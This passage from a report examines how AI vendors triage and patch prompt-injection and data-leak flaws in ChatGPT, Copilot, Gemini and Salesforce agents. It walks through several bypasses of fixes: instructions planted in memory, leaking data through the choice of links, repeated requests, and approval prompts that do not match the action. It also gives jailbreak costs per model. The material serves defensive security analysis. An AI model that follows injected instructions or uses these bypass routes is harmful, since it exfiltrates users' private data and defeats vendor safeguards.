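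The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or company network could not see it. Only OpenAI could fix the flaw. Radware submitted its report through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. The flaw became public on September 18, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025).

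Eight days later, Radware reported a way around the fix. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so the agent could no longer add private data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the agent could still open complete addresses that an attacker supplied. If the attacker supplied many, the agent's choice of which to open could reveal the data.

The rule therefore blocked one way of sending messages but not others. An attacker who knew that ChatGPT could not alter addresses knew which restriction to work around. The agent could still read strangers' emails, access private data and open outside links, and any new way of combining those abilities could restart the leak.

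Radware found a similar gap in another protection. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory once it had used connected services such as email in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and those services afterwards. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT would later read it and access the victim's email.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the agent no longer opens links from emails, except for some well-known ones. This restriction is broader because it depends on where a link comes from, regardless of how the attacker arranges the data. It also inconveniences users more, since a research agent sometimes has good reason to follow a link in an email. That may explain why OpenAI tried a narrower rule first.

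Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a separate advisory, criticizes vendors' protections as largely rule-based and reactive, and recommends monitoring how agents behave. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from this conclusion. Fixed rules can be very reliable, and the advisory's findings support only the narrower criticism that OpenAI's rule about altering addresses covered too little of what the agent could do.

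GitHub had already dealt with a closely related method. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found that hidden text in a proposed code change could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak private code through a series of ready-made image addresses. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, GitHub fixed the flaw by August 14 by turning off all images in the chat. Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI six weeks later, but the GitHub finding became public only on October 8, the date given in OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). A system that sent reports to every affected vendor might have prompted OpenAI to check for the same weakness in August.

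### Other fixes that left a route open

Microsoft's consumer Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from a web request, but only the first time the request was made. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how an attacker could get around it by making Copilot repeat the request. Varonis thinks Microsoft limited the check to the first request for performance reasons.

In the Reprompt attack, a victim who clicked a link placed an attacker's instructions in Copilot. After reporting Reprompt, Varonis found CoSnitch, which used the same kind of link with an extra, undocumented setting. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026 while it was still working on CoSnitch. The Next Web describes a third one-click attack that Varonis found, SearchLeak, which worked on the enterprise version of Copilot despite its additional protections.

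OpenAI had a comparable problem with links. In April 2025 Tenable reported that a link could make ChatGPT run an outsider's instructions as soon as the page loaded. OpenAI added protection against automatic submission, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. More than a year later, AgentForger used a link to reach a different part of ChatGPT. Engineers who fix one such flaw should check every other feature that accepts instructions through a link.

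Google has also had to revisit an earlier fix. SafeBreach first hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that the team later got past Google's new defences using ordinary app notifications. The user heard one question while Gemini's security check processed another, so the user's "yes" approved an action they didn't know about. Requiring approval is a strong defence only if the user is asked about the same action that the software treats as approved.

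### Speed and durability

The repairs that have been described in these cases mostly changed the software around the model, and their speed varied widely. OpenAI took four days to remove one setting, while Google had to separate its enterprise search service from Gemini Enterprise to fix GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the two products no longer share a language model or retrieval system. Engineers can't make that kind of change in a couple of days without risking failures for customers.

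Other repairs are harder to compare because companies seldom publish how long they take.

| Repair | Published speed | How the weakness can return |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the software | Four days to several months | Another feature provides the same access |
| Updating a classifier | About a day per round at Sangfor, less than three weeks for Fable 5 | Attackers find wording or methods that the classifier misses |
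| Retraining the model | No reliable figure for a single report | Attackers adapt, or a later model loses the improvement |

The Sangfor time leaves out any delay before staff confirm a failure, and the Fable 5 time includes negotiations with the US government, so neither shows how quickly a company would normally handle a report that its assistant is leaking data.

Software restrictions last longest when they remove something the attack needs. GitHub turned off images in that chat, which ended every leak through images, including by methods nobody had reported. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce confirms that its ForcedLeak patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches also cover many possible attacks, but how well they work depends on Salesforce keeping the list of trusted addresses accurate.

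A vendor can combine these repairs, as Google does for Workspace, by applying a quick restriction first and retraining later. If the vendor starts by turning off the affected feature, customers lose it for a while, but the vendor has time to test the permanent repair. Gavish writes that indirect injection isn't a problem a company can "solve" and move on from, so the later steps are still needed even when the first one works.

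### Where the time goes

Reproducing ZombieAgent took only four of the 81 days between Radware's report and OpenAI's fix. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours, Radware supplied them the next day, and Bugcrowd then confirmed the attack. Four weeks into the remaining 77 days, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again because Radware had asked for news. The public record doesn't show whether the report was waiting to be assigned or engineers were already working on a difficult repair.

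Tenable had a much worse experience with another flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. A file's name could contain instructions that the assistant followed, although the attack did not work every time. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* gives the full correspondence:

- **July 9, 2025.** Tenable asked GitHub for a contact. GitHub replied that researchers had to use HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not do.
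- **August 6.** Tenable noticed that the project's new security policy directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and sent its report there. Finding the right channel had taken four weeks.
- **September 10.** Tenable sent a video of the attack. Microsoft had requested screenshots or a video on August 6 and again on August 12, but Tenable did not see the messages until September 4.
- **October 3.** Microsoft decided that the behaviour was not a vulnerability, because users are supposed to open only folders they trust.
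- **October 20.** Tenable repeated the attack successfully. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers.

Tenable waited 86 days after its first message for a decision on whether its report was in scope, and according to its advisory, no fix will follow. Microsoft's position has some merit, since the victim must open a folder containing the attacker's file and may have to approve the assistant's actions. Tenable replies that a busy programmer may approve actions without understanding them. The two companies could have had this argument in July if GitHub had accepted the report by another route and Tenable had seen Microsoft's requests sooner.

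Some fixes take longer because the vendor releases them in parts. Fame Systems, an IT company, reports that Microsoft quietly released a partial fix for CoSnitch in February 2026, six months before the complete one. This is weak evidence because no other source describes the February change, but EchoLeak also needed further work after Microsoft's first attempt. A partial fix can protect users sooner, but it can also make a vendor's record look better than it is if the vendor counts it as the complete fix.

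CoSnitch took about eight months to patch, even though Microsoft rates the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 8.8. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates the report to December 2025 and the patches to August 18, 2026. The Critical rating is surprising because, under Microsoft's AI severity table, an injection that requires a click is normally rated Important. Microsoft's analysts may have given weight to other factors, such as how much data one click could expose.

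Microsoft credits three people, including one of its own employees, in separate entries for finding CoSnitch. They may have found it independently, which would mean others could have found it too during those eight months. Microsoft and Varonis both report no sign that attackers used it.

A vendor may fix a flaw without telling the finder right away. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about a month before it told Radware, which had found the flaw. Until then, Radware had no reason to retest the repair, although the finder is often the person best able to notice a gap. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and telling the finder on the day of the fix would be just as useful.

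### Why these cases don't give a typical time

Half of the ten repairs took roughly 11 weeks or longer, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the normal time to fix an AI flaw. Researchers usually wait for a repair before they publish, so flaws that remain open are mostly missing from the public record. If a vendor received 100 valid reports, fixed 60 within a month and left the other 40 open for more than a year, outsiders who saw only the repaired flaws would conclude that the vendor always finishes within a month.

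Other flaws never become public. Vendors find many themselves, and some finders have signed agreements that prevent them from publishing. Small leaks attract little attention, and security firms have a commercial reason to publicize dramatic ones. Radware, Varonis and Zenity sell products that protect companies from the kinds of attack they describe. Their commercial interest affects which cases appear in the table, though it doesn't make the dates wrong.

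The published record also can't show what share of serious flaws vendors repair. All ten flaws in the table have fixes, and vendors' refusals to fix a flaw, as in Tenable's case, rarely get as much attention. Google's figure that one in six generative AI reports led to a change doesn't give this share either, because its total included invalid reports. A useful repair rate would count only confirmed flaws, including those still open, and group them by severity.

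Even the dates can be uncertain. SecurityWeek reports that Noma told Google about GeminiJack in May 2025, while SC Media gives June. Google confirmed receipt in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The repair took about six months counting from May but about three counting from August, so a company that counts from acknowledgement would appear twice as fast.

Vendors could provide much better evidence by publishing three dates for every confirmed flaw: when the report arrived, when staff reproduced the flaw, and when the complete fix reached users. They would also need to list confirmed flaws they have not fixed, without describing how to exploit them.

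### Legal deadlines

State laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities, but not for fixing the flaws behind them. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

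California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. A researcher's demonstration that an assistant can leak email would not normally qualify. A vendor could therefore comply with the reporting deadline and still take eight months to fix a leak like CoSnitch.

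## Whether faster triage reduces harm

Fixing a flaw sooner prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have used it in the meantime. The argument for faster triage depends on four assumptions:

1. Attackers find the flaw themselves or learn about it from someone else.
2. They use it before the vendor fixes it.
3. The fix stops the attack.
4. The attackers can't easily get the same result another way.

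All four conditions have to hold for the same report. If each held for half of valid reports, independently of the others, faster handling would prevent harm in only one in 16 of them.

Published fix times for AI flaws don't show whether faster triage reduces harm, because they don't include how many people were harmed before each fix. Microsoft reported no victims of EchoLeak and no sign of attacks using CoSnitch, so faster fixes might have made no difference to its customers. For ordinary software, researchers have measured how soon attackers use flaws and how much late updates raise the risk of a break-in.

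### How much exposure faster triage removes

Suppose a report spends 10 days in triage and 80 in repair. Halving the triage time cuts the exposure, the time during which attackers could use the flaw, from 90 days to 85, or by 5.6%. Halving the repair time would cut it by 44%.

If attackers already use the flaw and do the same damage every day, harm falls by the same 5.6%. It falls further if they have yet to discover the flaw, because a shorter exposure makes discovery less likely and also leaves less time for attacks afterwards. If c is the small chance that attackers discover the flaw on any given day, and D is the number of days it stays open, the expected number of days of attack is about

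c × D² / 2

Cutting D from 90 to 85 lowers this by 11%, whatever the value of c.

Faster triage matters much more when engineers can act on the decision at once. The next table covers the case where an attack is already under way at a steady rate.

| Situation | Exposure with 10 days of triage | Exposure with 5 days of triage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair takes 80 days | 90 days | 85 days | 6% |
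| The repair takes 80 days, but a temporary block stops 90% of attacks once triage ends | Equivalent to 18 days | Equivalent to 13 days | 28% |
| Engineers can block the attack for good in six hours | 10.25 days | 5.25 days | 49% |

In the second situation, the temporary block removes the equivalent of 72 days of exposure, while halving the triage time removes five.

Triage can also reduce harm by changing the order of work. Suppose a team has 100 reports waiting and handles ten a day, and attackers are already using one of the reported flaws. If the team works in random order, the report of that flaw waits about five days on average. If an analyst notices signs of an attack when the report arrives, engineers can start on it the same day, even though the team works no faster overall.

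CISA applied this idea to federal agencies in a directive of June 10, 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria that now determine how urgent a repair is: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies get three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

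The invoice attack would arguably meet three of the criteria before any attacker had used it. Anyone can email the assistant, an attacker can send the invoice in bulk, and the hijacked assistant can send out private documents. The criteria fit jailbreaks poorly because a jailbreak that only produces text gives the attacker no control over anyone's system.

Agencies have until about December 7, 2026 to meet the new deadlines, so it's too early to know whether the directive prevents break-ins. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

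### How soon attackers use ordinary software flaws

Published figures on the speed of attackers vary widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites data from the security firm Rapid7 showing that attacks began an average of three days after disclosure. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days based on records from the security firm VulnCheck. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, finds a median of 272 days using CISA's list.

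| Source | Flaws counted | Typical delay after publication | Exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | 43 high and critical flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Average of 3 days | Not given |
| Garrity | 495 flaws newly recorded as exploited, first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days | 23.4% |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws on CISA's list | Median of 272 days | 12.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each source counts. If Rapid7 counted only flaws disclosed and exploited in the same quarter, none could show a delay of more than three months. Heaton's method can overstate delays because CISA's list began in 2021. A flaw that attackers first used in 2016 could not appear on the list for another five years, and the method counts those years as delay. Garrity's figures are the best of the three for this purpose because they use the earliest evidence of an attack.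 They also show the median falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Even these figures mostly describe what happens after publication, whereas triage and repair usually come before it. During triage, the danger is that someone else has already found the flaw or that the report has leaked. The relevant number is therefore the share of flaws that attackers use by the day of publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 116 of the 495 flaws by that day. They first used another 75 within 31 days after publication, and 148 more than a year after it.

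As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most flaws. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number of new CVEs in the same half-year. The 116 early cases therefore amount to about 0.3% of new CVEs. This estimate is rough because it misses undetected attacks and includes some that began on publication day. If AI flaws followed the same pattern, nearly all the benefit of fast handling would come from a few reports, and recognizing those would matter more than speeding up the whole queue.

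AI flaws may not follow this pattern. An injection is ordinary text, so an attacker needs no programming skill to copy one, and people share jailbreaks openly. VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to collect login credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These cases show that criminals now consider AI systems worth attacking, but the Langflow attacks relied on conventional software flaws, so they provide little evidence of how soon someone would use a reported injection.

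When a vendor repairs a hosted AI assistant on its own servers, any time saved in triage benefits every user. With installed software, customers must also apply the patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and 107 days for others. If a software vendor saves five days in triage, its customers may still take another three months to install the fix. Attackers can also use language models to examine a released patch for clues about the flaw, but a repair on the vendor's servers gives them no patch to examine.

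### Late updates and break-ins

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, estimated how much delaying updates increases the risk from skilled, well-resourced attackers. They compiled a history of 352 attack campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. They replayed the relevant campaigns against imaginary companies that ran five common Windows products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, and installed updates at different speeds. They counted a company as compromised if it was still running a vulnerable version when a campaign used the flaw.

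The researchers knew the month of each event but not always the day. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, they calculated the result twice, first assuming the update came first and then assuming the attack did.

| Delay before installing each update | Chance of compromise if the update came first | Chance of compromise if the attack came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 58.3% |
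| One month | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Three months | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Seven months | 86.1% | 87.5% |

These chances are for a company that a campaign targets, so they are much higher than an average company's risk. Di Tizio and colleagues summarize the first column by saying that a one-month delay multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they exaggerate the difference when both chances are large. The chance of compromise rises from 22.2% to 58.3%, or by a factor of 2.6.

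The study gives good evidence that delays of several months are dangerous, but much less evidence about short delays. Updating immediately instead of a month later lowers the risk by 36 percentage points if updates always arrive before attacks, but by less than six points if attacks always come first. Monthly data are too coarse to show the effect of triaging reports five days faster.

Installing only the updates that fixed published vulnerabilities worked almost as well as installing every update. Companies that took this approach and waited a month before updating needed 44 updates in 12 years instead of 357. Their chance of compromise was between 61.1% and 66.7%, compared with 58.3% to 63.9% for companies that installed every update with the same delay. This supports sorting flaws carefully before rushing to fix them.

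The replay can't show whether attackers would have switched to another flaw if a company had updated sooner, so the benefit of fast updates could be smaller than the table suggests. The study also measures how long customers take to install an existing fix, not how long vendors take to triage a report.

### Prompt injections in real use

Searches of the public web provide the clearest evidence that people try prompt injection outside laboratories. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They added a few thousand results from two services that scan internet-connected computers. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the main web archive,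 roughly one page in 120,000 contained a confirmed injection.

Few of these injections resemble the invoice attack. About 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and around 1,500 to improve how AI systems present a person, product or website. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections. Instructions to steal data were much rarer and mainly targeted customer-support assistants.

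The researchers also tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarize pages that contained them. Small models followed the planted instruction in 50 of 1,200 trials, or 4.2%. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed it in 5 of 800, or 0.6%. A low rate can still matter if many assistants read the same page, but most of these instructions would have caused little damage even when they worked.

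Most of the injections were also old. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. The people who wrote the injections were apparently reusing familiar phrases, not racing to exploit a new flaw before a vendor fixed it, so faster triage of new reports would have made little difference to most cases.

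Google searched the same archive and found similar results. Most injections were pranks, search promotion, or efforts to guide or deter AI systems. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

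Both searches count attempts and don't identify any person or company that lost data. They also cover only public web pages, while an attacker who wants a company's contracts would more likely send an email or share a file. Neither count would include the invoice attack. The searches therefore give little reason to think that injections on web pages have caused much harm so far, but they can't measure how often attackers use private channels.

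*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying account. It divides an attack into seven stages, from planting the text to causing the final damage, and counts at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more. These attacks are far more elaborate than the typical web injection, but they include research demonstrations as well as real incidents, so not all of them had victims.

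### Switching to another route

A fix can work and still not stop the attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Brodt and colleagues agree that any one jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models, but say the underlying weakness remains. An attacker can try a different company's model or reword the jailbreak, as Radware did with its injection after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak.

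FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models shows how easy the second option can be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts the attacks that were universal in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
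|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

If any of these models can give an attacker the help they want, fixing a jailbreak of Fable five days sooner prevents little harm. Jailbreaking Grok costs $58 and jailbreaking Gemini costs $278, so both developers would have to improve their safeguards before the attacker faced a cost in the thousands. Reporting jailbreaks to the developers of the weakest models may therefore prevent more harm than fixing the strongest model faster.

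The gap could be narrower or wider for a real attacker. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which work better against well-defended models but require more resources. Its automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, so it probably undercounted successful attacks. An attacker who needs an ability that only the best-protected model has can't switch to a less protected one.

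Switching models is also risky for the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, describes a race to find a weak model before security staff notice. Someone who has to try several models may give up or get caught. Fixing one model can therefore prevent some harm even when a weaker one is available, though nobody has measured how many attackers it stops.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, further limit the benefit of faster triage. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. Their developers also can't withdraw downloaded copies. Poireault reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability. A jailbreak of a leading model therefore gives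 attackers an advantage for only a few months before they can get similar help from a model that no vendor can repair. Speed matters more for new abilities, because a fix that takes eight months may arrive after that advantage has gone.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the attacker usually wants a particular victim's data. If the victim's company uses Copilot, hijacking Gemini doesn't help. Once Copilot's flaw is fixed, the attacker has to find another way into Copilot or return to older methods, such as stealing an employee's password. Fast repairs should therefore prevent more harm from injections and data leaks than from jailbreaks that work on several models, if they block the whole attack route.

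### The cost of haste

In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency all had serious outages within a week, which drew attention to the danger of rushed security work. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, examines the possible connection to AI. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

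Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to those repairs, although Senator Mark Warner thought there was good reason to believe that the outages were side effects of efforts to make systems safer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patches. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

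Even there, it's unclear how much haste contributed. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 29 deadline. The NSA's network failed on November 17, during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. CISA's directives bind only civilian agencies, so the deadline probably didn't apply to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The case shows that a security patch can disable an important system, but not that a slower schedule would have prevented the failure.

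A vendor can triage reports faster without rushing the tests that follow. If triage takes five days instead of ten, engineers still have as much time to check that a new restriction doesn't break the assistant or that a new classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests.

Hasty triage has a cost of its own, because analysts in a hurry may reject valid reports. Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports and each flaw normally stays open for 90 days, for a total of 9,000 days. Faster triage cuts this to 85 days per flaw, but the analysts now wrongly reject two more reports, and those flaws stay open for a year. The total becomes

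98 × 85 + 2 × 365 = 9,060 days

The vendor is slightly worse off than before. With one extra mistake, the total would be 8,780 days, and the faster process would still be worthwhile. A company that uses an AI agent to speed up triage therefore needs to know both how quickly the agent reads reports and how many valid ones it rejects.

### Measuring the harm from delay

Vendors that host their own models could measure much of this directly. Once analysts have confirmed a report, they could search the product's logs for the same technique and count how often anyone used it between the report's arrival and the fix. For the most dangerous flaws, CISA already requires federal civilian agencies to look for signs that someone broke in before the patch, because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize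 Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. AI vendors have the same reason to look, since an instruction planted in an assistant's memory could remain after the vendor fixes the flaw that let someone plant it.

The search would have to start early, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. After a 90-day repair, two thirds of the relevant records would be gone. Analysts would need to search for variants of the attack as well as the exact text in the report, and a classifier trained on the report could help.

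A vendor could count attacks to measure the harm done during a delay, but it would need a comparison to learn how much harm faster triage prevents. It could randomly choose which reports of similar, moderate severity to handle first, then compare the number of attacks before the fix in the two groups. It should leave out any report of a flaw that attackers are already using or that could cause serious harm. If attacks on moderate flaws are as rare as they appear to be in ordinary software, the vendor would need many reports to detect a difference, and several companies might have to combine their results.
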